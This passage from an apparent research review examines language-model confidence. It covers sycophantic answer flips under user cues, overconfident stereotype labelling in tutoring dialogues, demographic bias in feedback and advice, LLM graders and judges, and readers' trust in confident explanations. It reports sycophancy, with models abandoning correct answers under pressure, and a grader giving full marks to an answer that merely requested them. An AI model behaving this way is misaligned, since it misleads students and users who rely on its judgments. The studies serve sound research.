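Gupta and colleagues found stronger effects when they changed how models process the cue itself. They used four kinds of cue: a user's suggestion, an invented first answer presented as the model's own, an irrelevant detail about one of the wrong options, and a worked example with the wrong answer. All four act largely through the same attention heads. In three models, resetting eight heads to their outputs without the cue reversed 69 to 92 percent of flips, compared with at most 8 percent for eight random heads.

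Assistant training does not create these heads, since base models already have them. They play only a modest part in free-form answers, so the result may not carry over to written feedback.

Training can make models easier to sway without making them less sure. The researchers compared versions of Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 before and after the last stage of training, in which a program checks answers and rewards correct ones. The effect of a cue on the probability of the cued option grew in 12 of 13 comparisons, and 11 of these increases were statistically significant. Confidence without the cue did not reliably fall. On one set of Tulu questions, it rose by .011 while the effect of the cue grew by .050.

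### Margin and push

Confidence can predict flips without controlling them because a flip depends on two quantities. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, call the first the truth margin, which measures how strongly a model prefers the right answer to a particular wrong one before any pressure:

margin = log P(right answer) − log P(wrong answer)

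The second is the push, which is how much a cue lowers this margin. The answer flips when the push is larger than the margin. If a model has a margin of 2 on one question and 5 on another, a push of 3 flips only the first answer, so the smaller margin predicts the flip, but a push of 6 flips both.

The effect of a wrong suggestion depends heavily on who makes it and how sure they claim to be. Across 56 open-weight models, a wrong suggestion flipped 17 percent of answers when the user claimed to be very unsure, 47 percent when the user claimed to be very sure, and 55 percent when it came from an expert. Each model's margin without the cue was the same in all three cases. Mentioning the user's status without suggesting an answer flipped fewer than 1 percent.

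Confidence is also a weak predictor of how far a cue will shift a model. In Tulu, Gupta and colleagues found a correlation of only .08 between the margin without a cue and the shift the cue caused. The shift correlated much more strongly (.84) with how often certain attention heads attended to the letter of the cued option, though this attention may partly reflect an answer the model was already forming.

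Margin and push explain why confidence is only a moderate predictor, but not why steering failed. A larger margin should mean fewer flips if the push stays the same. Steering may increase both, however. If it doubles every difference between the options, a margin of 2 becomes 4 and a push of 3 becomes 6, so the model appears more confident but still flips. Gupta and colleagues did not test this, but De Marez and colleagues found a partial version of the effect when they compared base and instruction-tuned models. Tuning raised the typical margin by 10.75 and the push from pressure by a typical 2.67. The margin grew more than the push, and flips fell from 23.3 to 16.3 percent.

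### Holding on to an answer and giving it up

In an ordinary conversation, a model can see its own earlier answer, which also affects how easily it is swayed. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 3 12B two-option questions about the latitude of cities and measured its confidence from token probabilities. They then told it the answer and accuracy of another model, which they had invented so that they could set both freely. They either showed Gemma its first answer or replaced that answer with "xx".

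Gemma changed its earlier answer in 13.1 percent of cases when it could see that answer and 32.5 percent when it could not. After opposing advice, the rates were 39.2 and 85.0 percent. Seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by .21, although it contained no new information. When the researchers said that the visible answer came from another model, the resistance to changing it disappeared. This fits Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding that other models have extra confidence in their own answers.

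Gemma also gave contradiction too much weight. The researchers compared it with an ideal observer that updates its confidence by Bayes' rule. If a model is 80 percent confident and an adviser who is right 70 percent of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall to 63 percent:

(.8 × .3) / (.8 × .3 + .2 × .7) = .63

When Gemma could not see its first answer, its confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as it should have after opposing advice, but only 1.095 times as far after supporting advice. In the example, a drop 2.58 times the correct size would leave Gemma 37 percent confident, and it would switch answers.

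Even uninformative advice could change Gemma's answer. With two options, an adviser who is right half the time is no better than chance. When this adviser disagreed and Gemma's first answer was hidden, Gemma switched more than half the time if its initial confidence was below 77 percent. That threshold rose to 92 percent when the adviser's accuracy was 60 percent and to 96 percent when it was 70 percent.

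Models in these experiments were also more likely to switch answers when their initial confidence was low, but at the same initial confidence, switching still depended on the advice and on whether the first answer was visible. Showing the first answer raised confidence and reduced switching, so the experiment doesn't show whether models switched less because they were more confident or because they tend to repeat an answer they can see.

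### Confidence as a warning of bias

Low confidence is a good reason to check whether a hint has influenced an answer, but the check is still worthwhile when confidence is high. A cue can raise a model's confidence in the answer it suggests, so confidence is more useful when measured by asking the question without the cue.

Comparing a model's answers with and without a cue tests the cue's influence more directly than reading the model's confidence in either answer. If a student asks about a drug's target and writes "I think it's G12D", a tutoring system could also ask the model the question without the guess. If the answers differ, the guess may have mattered, although the system would need to sample both versions repeatedly to rule out chance.

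Ignoring every hint would make a model less accurate when the user is right. In Gemma-2-2B, Gupta and colleagues reduced attention to the user's suggestion to a tenth of its normal level. This removed 75 percent of the increase in cued answers caused by wrong suggestions, but also 76 percent of the accuracy gained from correct ones.

Challenging the model is not a reliable check either. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that challenges without new information make models abandon correct answers but don't lead them to fix wrong ones. Having the model reason before it answers helps more when it can work out the answer. In Tulu, this cut the flip rate from 84 to 10 percent on arithmetic but only from 92 to 64 percent on knowledge questions. The reasoning rarely revealed the cause of a flip. A keyword search of 109 flipped answers to knowledge questions in Tulu and OLMo found two possible mentions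 of the cue, but neither referred to it.

Comparing a model's answers with and without a cue can also detect some social bias, as when Testoni and Calixto added a patient's sexual orientation to a medical question. The comparison can't remove a stereotype that the model learned in training and applies without any cue. Gupta and colleagues did not test whether such stereotypes act through the same attention heads, so their results don't show whether low confidence would be a sign of them.

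## Do confident errors carry bias into feedback and advice?

Researchers have not yet shown that a model's confidence in a mistake makes its feedback more biased. The claim comes mainly from a study of AI language tutors by Arronte Alvarez and Fincham. Their evidence of overconfidence is good, but their evidence about feedback is much weaker. Other researchers have found clear social bias in the feedback and advice that models write, but most did not measure confidence.

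### Building the tutoring dialogues

Arronte Alvarez and Fincham started with 4,210 practice conversations between an AI tutor and people learning English through a course at a Southeast Asian university. They kept 1,844 conversations, each with at least 12 turns, and chose them to even out the numbers of men and women. After removing identifying details, they made a new version of each conversation:

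1. DeepSeek-V3.1 described the original's structure and style, the student's typical mistakes and the student's level of English.
2. The researchers drew an item from StereoSet. It was either a stereotype, an anti-stereotype (a statement that contradicts a stereotype) or neutral.
3. DeepSeek rewrote the whole conversation, keeping the features it had described and adding one turn that matched the item.

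Annotators removed the mismatched conversations, leaving 1,727, of which 610 contained a stereotype, 554 contained an anti-stereotype and 563 were neutral. These conversations are a harder and more realistic test than isolated sentences, because a model has to detect one remark in an ordinary lesson. But no student or tutor actually made these remarks, and all of them came through a single model.

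### High confidence in wrong labels

GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each conversation as a stereotype, an anti-stereotype or neutral. When the researchers asked them to reconsider, the models changed only 0.1 percent of their answers. The models then rated their confidence from 0 to 100, giving a single rating for the judgment under one prompt and a separate rating for each of the three labels under another.

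| | Accuracy | Single rating, right | Single rating, wrong | Separate ratings, right | Separate ratings, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.3% | 89.4 | 89.9 | 85.4 | 82.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 49.7% | 96.7 | 93.8 | 93.3 | 87.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.9% | 93.4 | 91.2 | 86.9 | 83.1 |

Guessing would be right about a third of the time, so the models had some skill. But the single ratings exceeded accuracy by 35 to 46 percentage points on average. Sonnet's ratings were slightly higher when it was wrong, so they didn't help identify its mistakes. Separate ratings lowered confidence, more for wrong answers than for right ones, but the two still differed by only 3 to 6 points.

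Of Sonnet's errors, 72 percent had a confidence of 80 or above, 24 percent were in the 70s and 4 percent were below 70. These shares must come from the separate ratings, because an average of 89.9 would require almost every error to be at the top of its band. The single rating probably put even more of the errors at 80 or above.

Arronte Alvarez and Fincham suggest that models are more overconfident about stereotypes than about facts. They base this partly on earlier studies, which found that models often revise factual answers when asked to think again. But they did not ask the models any factual questions, so the comparison depends on those studies, which used different models and prompts.

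Sonnet recognised 55.7 percent of the stereotypes, 17.7 percent of the anti-stereotypes and 89.8 percent of the neutral conversations. It therefore mislabelled about 270 stereotypes, 456 anti-stereotypes and 57 neutral conversations, and nearly three-fifths of its errors involved anti-stereotypes. It used the neutral label about 1,030 times, almost twice as often as it should have.

Missing an anti-stereotype counts as an error in this test, but it isn't necessarily bias. If a student writes "My grandmother repair motorbikes," the tutor might label the remark neutral and correct the verb. The feedback would be fine even though the label is wrong. A missed stereotype is more worrying because the tutor might let the remark pass or even build on it. The label alone doesn't show how the tutor would respond.

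### Does confidence influence the tutor's feedback?

The second experiment examined what a model writes after giving a wrong label. The researchers used only Sonnet, which had the lowest confidence-weighted bias score, although that score is just average confidence on errors. They asked Sonnet for a short explanation of its judgment and confidence, using words that express uncertainty, and for short feedback on the conversation's language and content, written as if Sonnet were the student's teacher.

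Two raters scored a random sample of 100 of Sonnet's errors on how well the wording of each text matched Sonnet's stated confidence.

| Match with stated confidence | Explanation | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| High | 75% | 68% |
| Partial | 23% | 31% |
| None | 2% | 1% |

The raters agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa above .61. Arronte Alvarez and Fincham conclude that confidence "strongly influences reasoning and feedback" and that overconfidence may amplify bias.

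The experiment can't show that Sonnet's confidence influenced its wording, because the researchers never varied that confidence. They compared the wording with the confidence Sonnet stated, which was nearly always high. A tutor that always wrote in the same assured tone could get almost the same scores, because its tone would match the 72 percent of errors with confidence of 80 or above, partly match the 24 percent in the 70s and clash with the other 4 percent. Sonnet's tone may well have varied with its confidence, but about four low-confidence errors are too few to establish that.

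The result for explanations is especially weak because Sonnet was instructed to put its confidence into words. The feedback instructions did not mention confidence, so the match there is more informative. But the raters saw no feedback that followed a correct label, so it is unknown whether Sonnet sounds more certain when it is wrong than when it is right.

The evidence for amplified bias is even weaker, because the raters did not score bias. They would give the top score to feedback that confidently repeated a stereotype if Sonnet had stated high confidence, and the lowest score to feedback that firmly challenged a stereotype if Sonnet had stated low confidence. Only about a third of the 100 errors would have been missed stereotypes, so even a good measure of bias would have had few relevant cases.

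The paper's statistics don't establish a link between confidence and bias. It reports a correlation of .46 between the explanation and feedback scores, but both scores measure matching wording, not confidence or bias. It also reports a chi-squared value of 3.76 as significant at the 5 percent level, but this is below the cut-off both for one degree of freedom (3.84) and for the four degrees of freedom of a three-by-three table (9.49). The two figures also contradict each other, because a correlation of .46 for 100 pairs of scores in the same table requires a chi-squared value of at least 100 × .46², or about 21.

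The experiment does support the narrower conclusion that a student would probably get little hint that the tutor might have misjudged the conversation. Sonnet stated high confidence in its wrong labels, and its feedback rarely sounded less sure.

### Biased feedback on identical essays

There is better evidence that feedback itself can be biased. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) gave four older models 600 persuasive essays by eighth-grade students and asked for comments to help each student revise. For each essay, they changed only a sentence describing the student, such as "The student is Hispanic / Latino" or "The student is White".

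The models read the same essays with different descriptions of the student, and the researchers identified the words that most clearly distinguished the comments for each description. Students described as English language learners got more corrections of spelling, vocabulary and verb forms, and fewer comments on evidence and argument. Students described as Hispanic also got more comments about their English. Students described as Black got more praise and more suggestions about identity, including how community service could "empower you and your peers as young Black leaders". Students described as White were more likely to get advice about evidence and argument.

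To measure these shifts, Tan and colleagues took the 20 most distinctive words for each description and calculated their share of all the words in the feedback, leaving out common words and words about the essay topic.

| Description added to the prompt | Share without a description | Change with the description |
|---|---|---|
| English language learner | 4.9% | +3.8 points |
| Learning disability | 3.3% | +3.3 points |
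| Unmotivated | 5.8% | +4.3 points |
| Black | 1.0% | +1.9 points |
| Hispanic | 1.7% | +2.0 points |
| Asian | 2.4% | +1.4 points |
| Female | 6.1% | +0.6 points |

These figures probably overstate the shifts, because the researchers picked the words from the same feedback they then counted them in, which guaranteed some increase. The word lists for race and gender also depended on the assignment. The lists for an essay on community service and one on a landform on Mars shared only 24 to 38 percent of their top words, although many of the others were near-synonyms. When the researchers gave only a student's name, the effects were smaller and less consistent. Still, the changes in what the models commented on are hard to explain without stereotypes, because the essays were the same.

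Tan and colleagues did not measure confidence, but their results show that feedback can be biased without a confident error. A reminder to capitalise "I" is correct advice, but it is biased to give one student that reminder while another gets help with their argument. A model's high confidence in both comments could be justified, so a confidence threshold would flag neither.

Their word lists also show why it is risky to judge a model's confidence from the tone of its feedback. Feedback to students described as high achievers used "consider" and "might" more often, while feedback to those described as low achievers used "should" and "correct" more often. The hedges seem to reflect politeness, because there is no reason the model would be less confident in its advice to the stronger students. Someone comparing tone with confidence, as the raters did in the tutoring study, could mistake that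 politeness for uncertainty.

A model's confident tone can itself be socially biased, since it may partly reflect who the model is writing to or how that person writes. *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026) reports that three models used more certain wording in persuasive messages aimed at men, with more words like "will" and "must" and fewer like "might". *It's How You Ask* (2026) describes large and consistent changes in models' output when users wrote in a hedged style associated with women, such as "Maybe we could draft an email together?" Signing the message with a man's or woman's name had only a marginal effect.

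### Overconfident graders

Grading is useful for studying confident errors in education because researchers can compare a model's judgment with a teacher's. Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, had seven open-weight models decide whether students' science answers met particular marking criteria. Average accuracy ranged from 69 to 78 percent, depending on the questions, the size of the models and how the researchers measured confidence. When the researchers pooled stated confidence and token probability, 86 percent of the values were above .8.

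Stated confidence was the best calibrated of the three measures tested, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of .166, compared with .229 for sampling agreement and .235 for token probability. The best-calibrated model, GPT-OSS-120B, had an average AUROC of .668. This means that a correct grade had higher confidence than a wrong one only about two-thirds of the time, though the researchers call this strong discrimination. To keep the error rate at 5 percent, a teacher could accept only 11 to 20 percent of the grades without checking them, even in the best cases.

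A confidence check can still save work. *CHiLLER* (2026) describes an exam grader that sends answers to a teacher when it is unsure of the grade. It sent 29 of 180 answers, including nine of the 12 whose grades were wrong by two marks or more. It did not send the other three. The developers had calibrated the grader on earlier exams, and it was overconfident on the new one. In a separate test, a poorly adapted version gave full marks with maximum confidence to an answer that only asked for them. This is an extreme form of cue bias, and feedback based on that grade would have praised an answer with no content.

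*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) found errors in 7.0 percent of the 2,389 comments that a model wrote for 70 students taking a mock statistics exam, although the model had the correct answers. The paper defined errors broadly, including anything that might confuse a student.

Models have similar problems when they judge other models' work. Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave 14 models 350 pairs of responses, each with one correct and one subtly wrong response. GPT-4o chose correctly 49.7 percent of the time, about the same as guessing, and its stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of .393. DeepSeek-R1 chose correctly 76.9 percent of the time and had an ECE of .121.

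None of these studies compared social groups. They show that a model can be confident in a wrong grade, but not that such grades are more common for some students than for others.

### Do model graders favour their own work?

Another kind of bias in grading is self-preference, in which a model overrates its own writing. For *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026) collected 360 feedback messages on students' descriptions of computer code. OpenAI's o1 wrote 90 of them and nine teaching assistants wrote the rest. Three researchers scored the messages without knowing who had written them, and o1 scored them using the same criteria.

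The human raters gave 79 percent of o1's messages at least eight points out of ten, compared with 62 percent of the teaching assistants' messages. o1 exaggerated this difference, rating its own messages higher than the humans did and the teaching assistants' messages lower. However, the researchers did not include feedback from any other model, so o1 may have favoured a style that many models share.

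Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, used a control for exactly this problem. They began with questions on which a judge model had given an inferior answer and measured how likely it was to prefer that answer to a better one. They then replaced it with an equally unsuccessful answer from a different model:

self-preference = P(prefers own inferior answer) − P(prefers another model's inferior answer)

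Llama-3.3-70B preferred its own inferior answers on the MMLU exam with a probability of 65.4 percent. Subtracting a control, its preference for other models' inferior answers, left 23.3 percentage points. The same subtraction reduced Llama-3.1-8B's figure from 35.5 percent to 0.3 points. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4 percent of the apparent self-preference exceeded the control. Most of the apparent self-preference came from judges choosing badly on questions they found hard, regardless of who wrote the answer.

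The researchers also measured how undecided the judges were, using the entropy of their votes. Entropy when a model judged its own answer correlated at .85 with entropy when it judged another's. They take this to mean that judging its own work does not change a model's confidence, although the two entropies could rise and fall together without being equal.

This seems to conflict with the ownership effect, in which models were more confident in an answer when it appeared in their own reply. But the judges here compared two answers in a prompt, and neither appeared in the model's own earlier turn. The control would be just as useful in research on stereotypes, where a high rate of confident errors may also be due to hard questions.

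### Medical, career and hiring advice

A few studies of advice record both confidence and differences between groups. The most direct is *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, which audits 25,380 assessments of dental X-rays to compare models' recommendations with and without demographic details about the patient.

| Changed after demographic details | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
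|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 45.6% | 9.7% | 5.0% |
| Diagnosis | 7.4% | 14.1% | 3.2% |
| Treatment plan | 9.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |

GPT-5.4's confidence changed much more often than its advice, while Claude changed its diagnosis more often than its confidence, so there is no fixed relationship between a model's confidence and its answers. These percentages count changes in any direction and treat each outcome separately, so they don't show whether the new recommendations were wrong or whether the models were especially confident in the ones that changed. Testoni and Calixto recorded accuracy and confidence together but did not count stereotyped errors.

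Models can also show unwarranted confidence by choosing between job candidates when there is no basis for a choice. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, found that models did not reliably abstain when two candidates were equally qualified. The models also selected candidates from different demographic groups at different rates, sometimes favouring groups that have historically faced discrimination. Abstaining on every tie would have prevented such differences in those cases. Overconfidence could plausibly produce bias this way, but a model may also fail to abstain because it has a habit of always answering.

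Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) found clear gender bias in models' career advice but did not measure the models' confidence. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, they used 86,000 prompts to ask models for advice on negotiating job offers. The candidates had the same qualifications and differed only in signs of gender. In the larger of two experiments, the prompts showed gender only through names and pronouns, and all four models suggested higher salaries for men. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest average gap, $15,915, and Llama 3.3 70B had the smallest, $1,594.

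The models also suggested different priorities, ranking remote work and parental leave higher for women, and company shares and help with relocation higher for men. These differences closely followed gender roles. Born and colleagues had 500 US adults rate how strongly each item was associated with a breadwinner or a caregiver. The more an item was associated with a caregiver, the less the models tended to prioritise it for men (rank correlation −.71).

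Each recommendation could be sensible by itself. A salary target has no single correct value, and many people of any gender want parental leave. The bias appears only when someone compares the advice given to similar men and women, so a single answer may contain no error that a confidence value could reveal. Asking the models how sure they were would still be useful, because a model that stated 90 percent confidence in both salary targets would be presenting a stereotype as reliable advice.

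Explanations may not reveal the difference either. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026) reports that models were one to three percentage points more likely to recommend doctors whose names suggested they were women, Hispanic, South Asian or Black than doctors with names typical of white men. The models never mentioned this preference in their stated reasons. The effect is small and runs against the usual direction of discrimination, but patients could not notice it by reading those reasons.

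### An experiment that would settle the question

To show that confidence carries bias into feedback, researchers would have to change a model's confidence, keep its judgment the same and measure bias in what it writes next. The tutoring dialogues with stereotyped remarks would be suitable material. An experiment could proceed as follows:

1. Have an open-weight model label each conversation, and keep both its right and its wrong labels.
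2. Put the label into the model's reply as fixed text. Steer the model toward high or low confidence after that point, and leave it unsteered in a third version.
3. In a separate run, ask for a confidence rating to check that the steering worked. Keeping this run separate prevents the number from affecting the feedback.
4. Ask the model to write feedback to the student, without mentioning confidence.
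5. Have raters score whether the feedback repeats, ignores or challenges the stereotype, and whether it adds another one. The raters should not know the label or the confidence condition.

The second step seems possible, because Kumaran and colleagues changed Gemma's stated confidence by steering just after an answer already in the prompt. With the label fixed, a difference in feedback could not come from a change of label. Steering before the judgment would be less useful. In their abstention experiment, Gemma's accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2 to 53.7 percent as steering moved from low to high confidence, because it also answered many more questions.

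The main result would be a difference between differences. If B is the share of feedback that raters find biased, then:

effect = [B(wrong, high) − B(wrong, low)] − [B(right, high) − B(right, low)]

Suppose B is 30 percent after wrong labels with high confidence and 20 percent after wrong labels with low confidence, while the figures for correct labels are 8 and 6 percent. High confidence then adds 10 percentage points of bias after wrong labels and 2 after correct ones, so the effect is the difference, 8 points. Detecting a difference between 20 and 30 percent would take about 290 conversations per condition, or probably fewer if both conditions used the same conversations. Detecting the 8-point effect would take more.

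Steering can damage a model's writing, so the researchers would also need to steer in random directions at the same strength for comparison. They could then repeat the experiment with written instructions, such as the 11 notes Miao and Ungar used to make models more cautious or confident. This would also work with commercial models, but a note urging confidence might change the feedback's tone whether or not it changed the model's confidence. Personas are a worse choice because they could introduce stereotypes of their own, although Xu and colleagues found that they change confidence while barely affecting answers.

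Assured wording could also affect the ratings, because raters might guess the condition from it or find the same remark more offensive when it sounds certain. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) describes a way to separate tone from content by swapping words such as "might" and "definitely" to assign hedged, neutral or confident wording at random. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) prompts a model to adjust the hedges in a text while preserving its meaning, and a similar prompt could be used here. Raters could score both the original feedback and a version rewritten with equal hedging. If high confidence led to more bias only in the originals, the wording would be the cause. If the difference remained after the rewriting, confidence would have changed the content of the feedback.

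Right and wrong labels would also tend to come from conversations of different difficulty. Researchers could control for this by inserting both labels into every conversation. But Zhao and colleagues found that replacing a model's chosen answer sharply lowered its confidence in many cases, so an inserted label would not have quite the same effect as one the model chose. Running the experiment with the model's own labels and again with inserted ones would show whether this difference matters.

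Finding no effect would also be useful, as long as the confidence ratings had clearly changed. It would suggest that lowering a tutor's confidence won't make its feedback fairer, and that schools should look for bias by comparing the feedback different students get on the same work.

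## How do readers respond to confident wrong explanations?

Confident errors in explanations and feedback are most harmful when people believe them. In experiments, readers struggle to tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones, and they trust an answer more when its explanation is longer or sounds more confident. Seeing a model's answer can also make people more accurate, so some of the extra trust is deserved.

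### What readers think a model knows

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared models' confidence with readers' confidence in the same answers. They recruited 301 people in the US, most of whom had no expertise in the subjects. Each person read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. Readers did not see the model's confidence. For multiple-choice questions, this was its token probability. For trivia, it was the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether its answer was true or false.

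The comparison gives two gaps:

calibration gap = ECE of readers' confidence − ECE of the model's confidence

discrimination gap = AUROC of the model's confidence − AUROC of readers' confidence

The "ordinary" columns below come from 122 people who read explanations in the models' default style.

| | ECE, model | ECE, readers, ordinary | ECE, readers, matched wording | AUROC, model | AUROC, readers, ordinary | AUROC, readers, matched wording |
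|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | .104 | .264 | .150 | .751 | .589 | .694 |
| PaLM 2 | .154 | .291 | .225 | .746 | .602 | .652 |
| GPT-4o-mini | .141 | .165 | .111 | .781 | .593 | .689 |

For GPT-3.5, both gaps were about .16. Readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the model's token probabilities separated them fairly well. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject did no better than the rest.

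The discrimination gap is a stronger finding than the calibration gap. The calibration gap for GPT-4o-mini was only .024, and the choice of questions may have widened the calibration gaps for all three models. The researchers picked questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, which made the sets harder than usual. GPT-4o-mini got 85 percent of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions right but only 63 percent of those in the experiment, so someone who knew the model's usual accuracy would have looked overconfident.

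### Length and wording

The other 179 people read explanations that varied in confidence and length. The researchers had prompted the models to sound unsure, somewhat sure or sure, and to write a long explanation, a short one or none. GPT-3.5's responses were typically 115 words with a long explanation, 34 with a short one and about nine with none.

Readers' confidence followed the wording closely for all three models. It also rose with the length of the explanation. The Bayes factor for long against short explanations was 25, meaning the data were 25 times as likely if length had an effect as if it had none. The extra words didn't help readers find errors. Average AUROC was .54 for long explanations and .57 for a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

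Since readers respond to wording, a model could in principle tell them how far to trust it. Steyvers and colleagues tested a rule with two thresholds, θ₁ and θ₂, where p is the model's confidence:

1. If p is at most θ₁, show the explanation that sounds unsure.
2. If p is between θ₁ and θ₂, show the one that sounds somewhat sure.
3. If p is above θ₂, show the one that sounds sure.

For GPT-3.5, the thresholds were .65 and .75, so an answer with a confidence of .46 would begin "I am not sure". Both gaps narrowed for all three models, as the "matched wording" columns in the table show.

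However, the researchers only simulated this rule. Participants saw wording chosen without regard to the model's confidence, and the researchers then kept only the ratings where the wording fit the rule. They also chose the thresholds that worked best on those same ratings, which probably overstates the improvement. The choice of thresholds doesn't explain the whole improvement, though, because readers' average ECE (.203) and AUROC (.649) across all the pairs of thresholds tried for GPT-3.5 were still better than with ordinary explanations.

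Judging the model more accurately did not help people answer the questions. On the multiple-choice questions, people also chose an answer themselves, and 82 percent of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of those questions. Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not raise people's accuracy, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell them which answer is right. Outside an experiment, a reader who doubted an answer could look it up.

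Prompting a model to sound unsure can also change the answer it gives. GPT-3.5 had correctly answered a physics question with A, but its short, unsure explanation gave D as the correct answer. Even a hedge that matches the model's confidence may mislead readers who understand it differently. USC Viterbi's *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (2026) reports that chatbots use "likely" for a probability of about 80 percent, while people take it to mean 65 percent.

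### Overconfidence passes from models to people

People become more overconfident after seeing a model's answer, even when it comes with no explanation. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) had people answer ten yes/no reasoning questions and state their confidence in each answer. Participants could then revise both. A control group got no new information, a second group saw the answer of GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, and a third saw the answer and the model's stated confidence. The analysis covers 1,161 of the 1,364 people who finished.

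| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 64.8% | 65.2% | 68.1% | 69.2% |
| Model's answer | 63.0% | 69.0% | 66.7% | 77.7% |
| Answer and confidence | 62.4% | 69.9% | 68.5% | 84.5% |

Seeing the model's answer alone raised people's accuracy by 5.6 percentage points over the control group, and seeing the answer and the model's confidence together raised it by about 7. Overconfidence rose from a starting level of about 4 points, by 4.2 points with the answer alone and by 7.6 with both. Showing the model's confidence therefore made people considerably more overconfident without significantly improving their accuracy further.

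Most of the harm came from answers in which the model stated less than 90 percent confidence, usually 80 to 90. Only about half of these answers were right. Seeing one raised people's overconfidence by 13 points, or by 16 if the confidence figure was also shown, and did not improve their accuracy. When the model stated more than 90 percent confidence, it was right nearly four times in five, and people's accuracy rose by 10 to 12 points. Higher stated confidence did go with higher accuracy, but readers had no way of knowing that an answer these models gave with "85 percent" confidence had only about a 50 percent chance of being right.

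People who were initially unsure changed the most. When their own confidence and the model's were both low, accuracy fell by roughly 3 to 4 points and overconfidence rose by 19 to 23. People who started with above-median confidence hardly changed.

Whether the trade is worth it depends on how someone uses the answer. The higher accuracy helps someone who only needs to choose yes or no. But Sun and colleagues show with a simple economic model that a person who also decides how much money or effort to stake on being right can end up worse off.

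### Reasoning text and false trust

Chatbots now often display their reasoning, or a summary of it, which could make wrong answers more convincing. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this with high-school graduates, who knew enough science to follow an argument but probably not enough to check it. Participants judged whether DeepSeek-R1 had correctly answered each of eight problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. Four of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. The experiment had five versions, with 25 people in each.

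The paper defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Explanation arguing for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
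| Explanation arguing for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

The paper concludes that reasoning text and one-sided explanations, which are written after the answer to justify it, persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Its results don't support this for reasoning text. People who saw it accepted almost 15 percentage points more of the right answers and the same share of the wrong ones. False trust was highest when people saw no explanation. The results for one-sided explanations fit the claim a little better, since people accepted 4 percentage points more of the wrong answers.

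Explanations that argued both sides were the most promising. They lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 7 percentage points and raised acceptance of right answers by the same amount. But each percentage is based on about 100 judgments, so these differences could easily be due to chance, and the main text reports no significance tests. Reasoning text led to the same overall accuracy as the two-sided explanations, 60.4 percent. The two-sided format deserves a larger trial before anyone uses it in a tutor.

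Participants who found the reasoning text helpful were worse at judging whether answers were right. They accepted 87 percent of the answers and judged 56 percent correctly, while those who found it unhelpful accepted 36 percent and judged 67 percent correctly. Belief in the answer may have come first, since people who already think an answer is right are likely to find the reasoning for it helpful.

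Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, found a similar gap between how good an explanation looks and how much it helps. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote explanations of why a statistical program had forecast a certain electricity use for a household. Explanations of this kind had scored 4 or more out of 5 in an earlier study. The same two models also stood in for human readers, so the results only suggest how people might respond.

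Across five tasks and 2,730 judgments, the explanations did not significantly improve readers' accuracy. In one task, readers estimated how far off a forecast was. They were right 45.0 percent of the time without an explanation, 47.9 percent with the real one and 45.8 percent with one written for a different week. Their confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81, 3.95 and 3.90, respectively. The paper attributes the rise in confidence to the mere presence of text, but the rise was small, and for the mismatched explanation it just missed statistical significance.

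The effect was clearer when the researchers corrupted the data behind the forecasts, for example by making winter consumption look far too low. Readers flagged 30 percent of these forecasts as unreliable when they came without an explanation and 15 percent when they came with one. The explanations described the corrupted figures as if they made sense.

### Learners and teachers

Students are especially vulnerable to confident errors because they ask about things they don't yet know. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) had people study a science or technology topic online with a chatbot that sometimes made factual errors. Most participants struggled to detect the errors, even though they had reading materials and the internet. Stevens News reports that learners had about a 15 percent chance of reporting an error, even with a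 small bonus for doing so. They answered 25 to 30 percent of practice problems correctly when they had encountered errors, and 60 to 66 percent when they had not. The gap is large enough to take seriously, although the study was a quasi-experiment and the groups may have differed in other ways.

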